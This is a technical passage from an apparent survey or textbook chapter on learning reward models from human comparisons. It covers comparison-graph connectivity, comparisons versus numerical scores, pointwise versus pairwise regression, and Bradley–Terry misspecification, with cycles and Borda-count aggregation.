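Shah and colleagues measure how well the comparisons connect the items using the graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix that records how often each pair was compared. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the smallest possible average squared gap between the scores of compared items, when the scores average zero and their squares add up to 1. With N items and n comparisons, the total squared error in the estimated scores is at most a constant times N/(λ₂n). If the graph falls into separate pieces, we can give all items within a piece the same score and different pieces different scores. Every compared gap is then zero, so λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite.

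A graph with few lines can still give a low error if it has no bottleneck. In an *expander*, each item is compared with only a small fixed number of others, but the lines are so well spread that the error is still of order N²/n. A *barbell*, two groups with every internal pair compared and a single line between them, has far more lines, but its error is as bad as the path's. In simulations with Thurstone's normal noise, error was likewise lowest for the complete and star graphs and highest for the path and barbell, including when the true scores were chosen to be the hardest for the star or the complete graph.

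The shape of the graph does not matter if the developer only wants to predict more comparisons of the same pairs. Shah and colleagues prove that the average squared error across the compared pairs is of order N/n for any connected graph. On the path, the estimate is accurate for the gap between neighbours but not for the gap between the ends. The difficulty is in generalising from the pairs that annotators compared to the pairs that the reward model will have to rank.

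### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to any family of reward models, including neural networks. They consider two reward functions, f and g, from the family and ask how much the two disagree about reward gaps. In its general form, their *connectivity degree* is

smallest value, over all f and g, of (average squared disagreement on training pairs) / (average squared disagreement on test pairs)

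Low connectivity means that two reward functions can agree on nearly every pair the annotators saw and still disagree on the pairs that matter later. When each item has its own score, connectivity is a multiple of λ₂. When scores are weighted sums of features, it depends on the feature differences. In the example with correctness and length, if the two vary independently in the test set, connectivity is 1 when the correct answer is shorter in half the training pairs, 0.1 when it is shorter in 5%, and 0.02 when it is shorter in 1%. If the correct answer is never shorter, connectivity is 0, because weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) agree on every training pair.

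The second factor is the *margin*, the size of the true reward gap. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so widely separated responses tolerate larger errors. For any threshold k, Pukdee and colleagues prove that with high probability

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · complexity / (k² · connectivity)

where D is a constant and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A high k makes the second term small but leaves fewer pairs in the first, and the bound holds for whichever k gives the best result. The proof assumes that the scores are bounded, that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the family contains the true reward. The complexity term also hides a cost of large margins. It contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest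 score allowed, because nearly unanimous verdicts say little about the size of a gap.

They tested both factors on artificial data, with 16 items and a small neural network as the true reward. Spacing the true scores evenly while keeping their order raised accuracy when comparisons were few, but helped less as the data grew. In another test they changed how the losing responses were chosen. Connectivity was about 4 when the losers were a broad mix, 0.03 when they were nearly always very poor responses, and 0.006 when they were nearly always very good ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

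A test on real data used four reward models, each trained on 10,000 comparisons. Each model was a weighted sum of the entries in a fixed embedding from Llama 3.1 8B, and all four were tested on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Among the training sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus heavily on safety, and SHP comes from votes on Reddit answers.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
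|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on both margins and connectivity. SHP has smaller margins than the two safety collections but better connectivity to the test pairs, and it yields higher accuracy than either. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it yields the highest accuracy.

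This support is weaker than it looks. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the test labels, so the last column measures agreement with that model and not with people. Almost any ordering of the four datasets would have fitted some combination of the two explanatory factors, and a simpler explanation for UltraFeedback's lead is that its training and test pairs come from the same source. The margins also come from the fitted models, since the true margins are unknown. Taken at face value, a gap of 9 means that annotators agree more than 99.98% of the time, so the margins may reflect how far the scores grew in training more than the responses themselves. It is also puzzling that the estimated connectivity for UltraFeedback is 0.0009, since training and test pairs with the same distribution have a connectivity of 1 by definition. The connectivity estimates are perhaps useful for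 comparing datasets, but not as absolute measurements.

Connectivity is still a useful check because a developer can estimate it from the embeddings of the pairs alone, before collecting any verdicts. A larger family of reward functions contains more possible pairs of functions f and g, so connectivity cannot rise as the family grows. If it is poor for weighted sums of an embedding, it will be no better for a richer model built on the same embedding.

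### Comparing responses across prompts

The argument from shared features does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues note this and ask why annotators should not compare an answer about sleep with an answer about tax. If each response still appears only once, the graph remains a set of separate pairs, but the feature differences become more varied. Features of the prompt, such as its topic, cancel when both responses share the prompt but not when the prompts differ. This cancellation is the shift ambiguity expressed in features.

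Sun and colleagues' main argument is that annotators tend to judge more accurately when they compare responses to different prompts. Responses that one language model gives to the same prompt tend to be about equally good, so annotators often pick the worse one. Suppose the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise. They then pick the better response 72.5% of the time. If average quality also varies between prompts by the same amount, the gap between two random responses to different prompts has twice the variance, and annotators pick the better one 77.8% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts are at least as accurate on average as comparisons within a prompt whenever the rewards have symmetrical, single-peaked distributions of the same shape and annotators' accuracy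 rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which works best when compared responses are close in reward, and with the earlier finding that closely matched responses give the most precise gaps, because the target here is a shared weight. The information one comparison gives about a weight is p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference, where p is the win probability. With a weight of 1, a feature difference of 0.5 gives 0.06, a difference of 1 gives 0.20 and a difference of 5 gives 0.17. The maximum, 0.44, comes at a difference of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Comparisons between nearly identical or very unequal responses therefore give little information about the weight.

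Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between responses to the same prompt or between responses to two random prompts. They then used each model to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Across six language models and two datasets, training on comparisons between prompts led to better choices. The benefit depended on how similar the responses to a single prompt were. When the researchers took the two middle-ranked of ten responses, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons between prompts helped a great deal. When they took the best and worst of the ten, most of the advantage disappeared. Randomly drawn pairs, the only kind available in practice, had reward gaps almost as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs.

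When responses share features, a developer can train a reward model without using pairs during training. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that saw each response alone, labeled "won" or "lost", and used the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. A response that beat a weak one gets the same label as a response that beat a strong one, but differences in opponent strength average out over many responses with similar features. The classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry reward models overall, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

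Existing "golden" reward models, rather than people, made these comparisons, with random errors added to their choices. The same models also measured how good the selected responses were. A golden model scores every response on one scale, so it can easily rank an answer about sleep against an answer about tax. But if it learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, as most reward models do, its training data did not determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another, so some of its labels reflect arbitrary offsets. Human annotators would instead have to decide what it means for advice about sleep to be better than advice about tax, and might simply choose the question they found more interesting. That influence cancels when both responses answer the same prompt.

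## Why ask for comparisons instead of scores

Many of the difficulties described so far would disappear if annotators scored each response out of 100. A developer could then fit a reward model by ordinary regression. Each response would have its own label, so the developer would not need a path through a comparison graph to relate it to the others.

Another argument for marks is that they seem to include everything a comparison provides, but *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) sets out this argument and rejects it. An annotator who gives the sleep plan 80 and the one-sentence answer 65 has ranked the two and said how far apart they are. The argument rests on the *data processing inequality*, a theorem that no calculation can add information to the data it starts from. Subtracting two marks and keeping only the sign gives a comparison. If people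 compared responses that way, an estimate based on comparisons could never beat the best estimate based on marks.

The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the errors in comparisons come from errors in scores. Someone comparing two answers may notice that one explains what to do tonight and the other doesn't, without scoring either. If judging this way produces smaller errors, a developer can learn more about the true rewards from one comparison than from two scores.

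### Seven tasks, scored and compared

Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They turned the numbers into comparisons by subtracting each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted how often these comparisons and the direct ones were wrong.

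| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, derived from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a box that a circle fills | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
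| Relevance of an image to a search | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

On six of the seven tasks, direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores. Both scores in each derived comparison came from the same worker, so a habit of guessing too high on everything cannot explain the extra errors.

The size of the advantage varies widely. With about 50 workers in each group and a few answers from each, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance, so the results for spelling and taglines are effectively ties. The figures also changed between versions of the work. In 2014, Shah and colleagues reported fewer errors for direct comparisons than for scores on all seven tasks. On the distance task, the error rates were 17% for comparisons and 46% for scores.

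Of these tasks, judging taglines is the closest to judging chatbot answers, and comparing had no advantage over scoring there. Taglines and image relevance have no correct answers, so "error" in those two rows measures how often workers disagreed. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, which asking the question differently would not remove.

Scoring took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing, partly because a worker who compares gives only one answer for every two items. In the age task, ten photographs make five pairs, so the median times come to about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per estimated age.

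Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, later ran a formal test on six of the tasks, leaving out the circles. They measured how much the win rates differed between 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from scores, then repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two groups to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The real difference had a p-value of 0.003. The test does not assume the Bradley–Terry model or any other, so it is good evidence that people do not compare by scoring privately and subtracting. It does not show which method is more accurate.

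### How much less noise a comparison needs

Lower noise is not enough to make comparisons the better choice, because each verdict also says less than a number. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two effects balance when errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose there are N items and n judgments, spread evenly. If σ_c is the standard deviation of the error in one score, the average squared error in an item's estimated quality is

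σ_c² · N/n

For comparisons whose noise has standard deviation σ, the corresponding error in the worst case lies between

b_low · σ² · N/n and b_high · σ² · N/n

where b_low and b_high depend on σ and on the range of true scores, but not on N or n. Comparing is therefore better if b_high·σ² is less than σ_c², and scoring is better if b_low·σ² is greater than σ_c². Because N/n appears in every expression, collecting more judgments or adding more items does not change which method wins.

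The rule leaves a wide range of cases undecided. If true scores lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, the constants in the 2014 version guarantee that comparing works better only when the noise in scores is about 100 times as large as σ.

A simpler calculation for one pair gives a more realistic threshold. Suppose annotators score both responses many times, and a developer records only which response scored higher each time. If the responses are closely matched and the size of the noise is known, discarding the size of the differences multiplies the variance of the estimated gap by π/2, or about 1.57. Direct comparisons make up for this loss if the standard deviation of their noise is at least 20% lower than that of the difference between two scores. The required reduction grows to 34% when the better response wins 84% of direct comparisons and to 64% when it wins 98%, because more lopsided verdicts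 provide less information about the size of the gap.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' true values from the workers' answers on the three tasks where this was possible. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and averaged the scores. They then checked both sets of estimates against the correct answers, rescaled so that the largest had a size of 1.

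| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Pairs in the right order, comparisons | Pairs in the right order, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |

The last two columns restate the paper's rank correlations as percentages. Scores had a slightly lower squared error than comparisons for spelling, where the two methods' error rates were the closest of the three tasks. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and scores still ranked the paragraphs less accurately. Scores may have ranked distances poorly because one wild guess can greatly shift an average of five numbers, while a wrong verdict in a comparison counts only once.

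The 2014 version recommends trying both methods on a few items with known answers and choosing comparisons if their noise is low enough. A chatbot developer can do this for factual accuracy but not for overall quality.

### What two judgments share

Some errors affect both judgments in a pair equally, so subtracting one from the other removes them. Suppose the sleep plan deserves 7 out of 10 and the one-sentence answer deserves 6. A strict rater takes 2 points off every score, and a lenient one adds 1. If the strict rater sees only the plan and the lenient rater sees only the one-sentence answer, the marks are 5 and 7, which puts the worse answer ahead. If both raters mark both answers, the strict one gives 5 and 4 and the lenient one gives 8 and 7, so both put the plan ahead by 1.

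In symbols, let rater k's mark for a response be q + b_k + e, where q is its quality, b_k is the rater's leniency and e is a random error. When the same rater marks A and B, the difference is

(q_A + b_k + e_A) − (q_B + b_k + e_B) = q_A − q_B + e_A − e_B

With enough raters, differences in leniency would also average out of scores given separately, but slowly. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points for leniency and 1 point for random error. The difference between two marks then has a variance of 2 if one rater gives both and 6.5 if two raters give one each. A developer who assigns responses to raters at random therefore needs more than three times as many marks to get the same precision as one who has the same rater mark both responses.

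A comparison also removes differences in how raters use the scale. One rater may give scores from 1 to 10 while another stays between 6 and 8. Subtracting one response's score from the other's still leaves the second rater with smaller gaps, but both raters pick the same winner. A bias that favours one of the two responses, such as a liking for headings, affects both score differences and comparisons.

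When one person judges both responses, their leniency cancels out of the difference between the two, so annotators could also give a number for that difference. Whitfill and Slocum, who argue that choices of the better response cannot settle trade-offs between prompts, collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, which took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better one. One highly valued improvement, at 6.34, replaced a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. Another pair, in which both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, had a value of 0.13.

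A model trained on these payments predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on verdicts alone, so the payments are not pure noise. But training on payments would naturally help a model predict them. The annotators also never spent any money, so the amounts may not reflect what the improvements were worth to them.

### The same rewards, fitted singly or in pairs

Experiments that ask people different questions mix the effect of pairing with the effect of the question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, isolate the effect of pairing by fitting two models to the same numerical rewards. *Pointwise regression* makes each predicted score match the observed reward, by minimising the average of

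(r(x, y) − observed reward)²

*Pairwise regression* takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the predicted gap match the observed one, by minimising the average of

[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (observed reward₁ − observed reward₂)]²

Lee and colleagues assume that the average reward of a response y to a prompt x is f(x, y) + b(x). The model can represent f, but b can be anything that depends only on the prompt, such as how harshly a grader marks a difficult subject. Like the unknown shift in rewards learned from comparisons, b cancels when we subtract the average rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

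An example with two prompts and eight marks shows what can go wrong when it does not cancel:

| Prompt | Marks for plain answers | Marks for plans |
|---|---|---|
| Marked generously | 6, 6, 6 | 7 |
| Marked harshly | 3 | 4, 4, 4 |

On each prompt, a plan scores one point higher than a plain answer. But plain answers average 5.25 overall and plans 4.75, because most of the plans answered the harshly marked prompt. Pointwise regression on layout alone therefore gives a plan an estimated effect of minus half a point. Pairwise regression gives an estimate of plus one point, since every gap between a plan and a plain answer to the same prompt is 1. More marks in the same proportions would not correct the pointwise estimate. The pointwise model would need features that distinguish the prompts, so that it could fit a base level for each.

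Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the errors of pointwise and pairwise regression. For a finite set of candidate functions, the pointwise bound includes twice the average squared error of the best function in the set. This term does not shrink with more data, even if b causes all of that error. The pairwise bound has no such term. Upper bounds alone do not prove that pointwise regression does worse, so Lee and colleagues also construct a problem on which it fails while pairwise regression succeeds.

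Differencing can make estimates worse when there is little or no disturbance to remove. If nearly all the responses to each prompt are of one type, the gaps within prompts give almost no information about how the two types differ, but pointwise regression can still compare plain answers to one prompt with plans for another. Lee and colleagues show that, for models that are weighted sums of features, pairing removes the bias from b but can increase the variance of the estimate, depending on how much the features vary within prompts.

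Their simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt shows both effects. When the rarer type of response appears 2% of the time, only about 30 prompts are expected to have both types. Without a prompt-level disturbance, pointwise regression led to better choices than pairwise regression in all eight simulated problems, at every nonzero frequency tested. With the frequency fixed at 2%, pairwise regression led to better choices once the disturbance was large enough.

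Another experiment compared the methods on responses from a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. Both methods learned a weighted sum of the same 3,072 features from 800 prompts, then chose responses to 200 new ones. Three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, pairwise regression had significantly lower regret than the other method. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three reward models.

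Two of the three reward models, both from the Skywork family, learned from preference data, so their scores may include arbitrary offsets between prompts, which would favour pairwise regression. But the largest reduction came with the third, ArmoRM, which learned to predict ratings, so these offsets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Lee and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Pairing improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech recordings, but neither approach was consistently better in the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Lee and colleagues' proofs concern squared errors in numerical gaps and don't show whether the ranking loss involves the same trade-off.

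### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked people to both score and compare the same pairs of responses. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose between the two and said how strong their preference was. Three to five people judged most pairs.

The two kinds of judgment agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is evidently too coarse to capture some differences that people can see. The two judgments were not independent, because the same annotators had just rated both responses and their ratings may have influenced their preferences.

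Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data and method | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0% |
| Preferences, ordinary ranking loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. With the ordinary ranking loss, though, preferences did worse than ratings, and they matched ratings only when the training objective accounted for how strong each preference was. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so an accuracy near 93% has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. The difference between 92.7% and 93.0% is therefore negligible, and the gain from combining the two formats is small enough to need confirmation.

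How the data was prepared may also have disadvantaged the ranking loss. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and another 22% on which annotators' preferences roughly cancelled out. This makes the labels more reliable but removes much of the disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate how far apart two responses' scores are. In early experiments, they found that Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences derived from ratings performed comparatively poorly, which is consistent with the crowdsourcing results.

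Ratings have an advantage when a developer needs a fixed threshold. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, and each level has a stated meaning, so the developer can discard every response below 3. On RewardBench, the scores from the best model trained on preferences ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and each score is meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data and Bradley–Terry models for RLHF.

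Developers who use AI systems as annotators also have to choose between comparisons and scores. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a study of models that judge robots' performance, compared their outputs with human preference ratings on 1,000 test cases. For its own model, the correlation was 0.55 when judging pairs and 0.42 when scoring cases singly, and the other models showed the same pattern. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, models that read both responses together and picked one reached at most 90.0% on RewardBench, below the models that scored each response separately. They suspect that picking a winner is harder because the model has to score both responses implicitly and then compare the scores.

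### Learning from both

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on comparisons and ratings at once. The network computes a shared set of features and has two output layers. One produces a single score and learns from comparisons through the ranking loss. The other predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and learns through squared error. The developer adds the two losses. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts and responses, which is convenient because simple preferences are easier to collect in large numbers than detailed, high-quality ratings.

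Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy could exploit the resulting reward model on prompts unlike those in its training data. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling with up to 405 responses per prompt, and a larger reward model judged the results. The joint model led to better responses than any alternative they tried, including a method meant to stop policies from exploiting length. Using its comparison output alone worked about as well as averaging that output with the predicted ratings, which suggests that the ratings helped mainly by improving the shared features. In best-of-N sampling, averaging two separately trained models did worse than using an ordinary reward model alone, because the weaker ratings model made the combined score worse.

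The comparisons also improved the predicted ratings. With the same ratings data, a joint model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion. The evidence about trained policies is less direct, because the evaluations came from a reward model rather than from people.

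## When no single score fits the choices

A developer can fit the Bradley–Terry model to any comparisons, even when no set of scores can reproduce the observed win probabilities. Statisticians call this mismatch *misspecification*. Training still lowers the ranking loss, and the reward model still returns a number for every response. But the fitted scores are a compromise between conflicting choices, and they depend partly on things unrelated to quality, such as how often annotators saw each pair.

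### When the odds split into two factors

Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for a fit. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a comparison picked at random from the data has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. Scores can reproduce the win probabilities if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every compared pair. The left-hand side is the number of times y beats y′ for each time it loses. These odds must split into one factor for y and one for y′, and each response must keep the same factor against every opponent. The score is then log h.

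*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an equivalent check. Around any loop in the comparison graph, the log-odds of each response against the next must add up to zero. A graph without loops passes automatically. Most preference datasets have no loops because each response belongs to only one pair, so giving each response its own score could match any win probabilities. A reward model that computes its scores from shared features may still fit badly, but the cause could be the features rather than the Bradley–Terry assumption.

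Some ways of building a dataset guarantee the condition. Suppose a strong language model writes every winner and a weak one writes every loser, independently of each other. If p₊(y|x) and p₋(y|x) are the probabilities that the strong and the weak model write y, then

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = [p₊(y|x) · p₋(y′|x)] / [p₊(y′|x) · p₋(y|x)]

so h is p₊/p₋. Say the strong model answers the sleep question with the plan 60% of the time and with the single sentence 40% of the time, while the weak model does so 20% and 80% of the time. The plan beats the sentence in 48% of the records and loses to it in 8%. (The rest contain two identical answers.) The odds are 6 to 1 and the reward gap is log 6, or 1.79. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly although nobody compared the answers, and the score measures how typical a response is of the strong model. If the strong model uses more headings than the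 weak one, headings will raise the score.

Independence between the winner and the loser is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to fit, but not necessary. When an annotator chooses between two samples from one policy, a very good loser suggests an even better winner, so the two are dependent even if the annotator follows the model exactly. Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for independence as a check on the model, but data can fail that test and still fit the model.

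They also warn about pairs in which someone made the winner by editing the loser. The winner depends heavily on the loser, and the win may reflect only the purpose of the edit. For example, one editor might shorten answer A into B, another might add missing detail to B to get C, and a third might make C friendlier and end up with A. If every edited version counts as the winner, B always beats A, C always beats B and A always beats C. Edited pairs that never form such a loop do no visible harm, though their scores may still mix up different kinds of improvement.

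### The nearest fit to a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A 70% win rate has log-odds of 0.85, so the total around the loop is 2.54, but score differences around a loop must sum to zero. The loss is lowest when each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins 70% of the time against one opponent and 30% against the other, which is half its comparisons. Equal scores match that exactly, so the fitted model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

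The loss at this fit is 0.693. A model that gave each pair its own win probability could reach 0.611, and the difference, 0.082, is the divergence that no choice of scores can remove. Xing derives a formula for this divergence when the log-odds are small. It is one eighth of the average squared log-odds left over after fitting scores, which gives 0.090 here.

The nearest fit changes if annotators see some pairs more often than others. With eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the same win probabilities give A a score 0.68 above B's, with C halfway between them. The model predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, but C actually wins 70% of the time. A developer who looked only at the scores would see a clear ranking, but that ranking comes from how often each pair was compared.

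A violation can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example of Xing's, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but annotators notice some differences more easily than others. C's faults are obvious beside B and easy to miss beside A. In the model, the log-odds equal the reward gap times an attention multiplier, which is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. Comparing each pair equally often gives:

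| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 0.98 |
| B | 40.1% | – | 88.1% | 64.1% | 1.11 |
| C | 40.1% | 11.9% | – | 26.0% | 0 |

A beats both B and C and is the best response, but B gets the highest score because it beats C so often. Collecting more comparisons would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

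Pukdee and colleagues tested what training does in such cases, using the artificial data from their other simulations, which had 16 items with known scores. They added small cycles to the win probabilities, in which item A gained wins over B, B gained as many over C, and C gained as many over A. Each item's total wins stayed the same, so the original scores still fit best, but they no longer reproduced the win probabilities.

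| Comparisons | Score error, model holds | Score error, cycles added | Win probability error, model holds | Win probability error, cycles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the nearest fit equally well with and without cycles. The errors in win probability stayed much larger with cycles, and more data would not have removed those errors. The experiment confirms that training finds the nearest fit, but the researchers built the cycles so that the nearest fit would be the true scores. With real violations, the nearest fit is not guaranteed to be the true scores, as the three-response example shows.

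### Violations in real choices

The largest recent test, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.8 million public Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. It found that the Bradley–Terry model underestimates how often the stronger of two closely related chatbots wins. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. For two versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, relative to unrelated pairs. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern.

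Correlated errors would explain this. Two near-copies tend to share whatever a voter happens to like or dislike, so those reactions cancel and the vote depends on the few details that differ. This makes the comparison less noisy, so the better model wins more often than its score implies. Thurstone's simplest model, like Bradley–Terry, assumes that errors are uncorrelated.

Two samples from one policy are near-copies too, so the same distortion could affect reward models, exaggerating the gaps between similar responses relative to those between different ones. Bakshi and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because Arena scores a chatbot across many prompts, while a reward model scores a response to one prompt. In a dataset of human judgments on summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same policy, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

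Xing looked for cycles in an earlier release of Arena votes, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the squared log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce an average misfit of 2.5% (p = 0.008). This is good evidence against an exact fit, but the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that loss was noise. The evidence was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side.

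Larger violations appear when AI systems make the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight language models repeatedly choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, any statistical model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise implies that A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly every task, the language models broke this rule more than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete.

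Chawla and colleagues explain the cycles with a mixture of several consistent rankings, which often predicted unseen pairs better than a single score did. Not every ranking in the mixture represents a set of values. It took almost five rankings to account for one small model's answers about which American city has more people, a question with a correct answer. Another model placed Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in the main one. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns as a mixture. Developers who use AI annotators should still expect some choices that no single reward can reproduce.

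### One score for a mixed population

Annotators who each have consistent preferences can still produce a cycle when their votes are combined. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, if at least three annotators hold rankings drawn at random, either uniformly or from a common Luce model. A single cycle among hundreds of responses may matter little, since it can involve three mediocre answers and narrow majorities.

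Pooling has a more serious effect on what the scores mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one set of scores to pooled choices ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average rate at which a response beats the others. They assume that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that each response can have any score. A response with a higher score has more expected wins, so by the wins-matching rule the order of the scores is the order of the win rates. The table above was an example. (The proof includes a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order the same.)

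Borda count differs from average utility because it uses only each response's place in a person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the response's percentile among all the alternatives, averaged over people. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts the same whether it spares someone a minor annoyance or changes their life. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises mostly well-off students on college admissions. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

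Borda count ranks responses by average utility if each person's utility for a response is the population average plus an independent error, and the errors follow the same reasonably shaped distribution for every response. Real disagreements about values rarely fit this description, because someone who values one response more than average tends to value similar responses more too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons, however many it has. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. Someone who wants A to finish above B can vote against B in every comparison, even when they think the alternative is worse.

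How much of the strength of people's preferences gets through depends on choice noise. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A to B, with a reward gap of 0.1, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 10. On average B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 3.94. If everyone chooses without noise, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. With logistic noise, A's win probability is

0.6 · σ(0.1) + 0.4 · σ(−10) = 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.315

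so A wins only about 31% of the time and B gets the higher score. Those who barely care choose almost at random, while those who care a great deal nearly always choose B. Noise has let some of the intensity into the data.

Noise helps only partly. The fitted gap is 0.78, much less than the average gap of 3.94, and it would hardly change if the minority's gap were 5 or 100. Noise also doesn't always produce the right order. If 80% of people prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 10, B is better by 1.2 on average, but people choose A 58.5% of the time.

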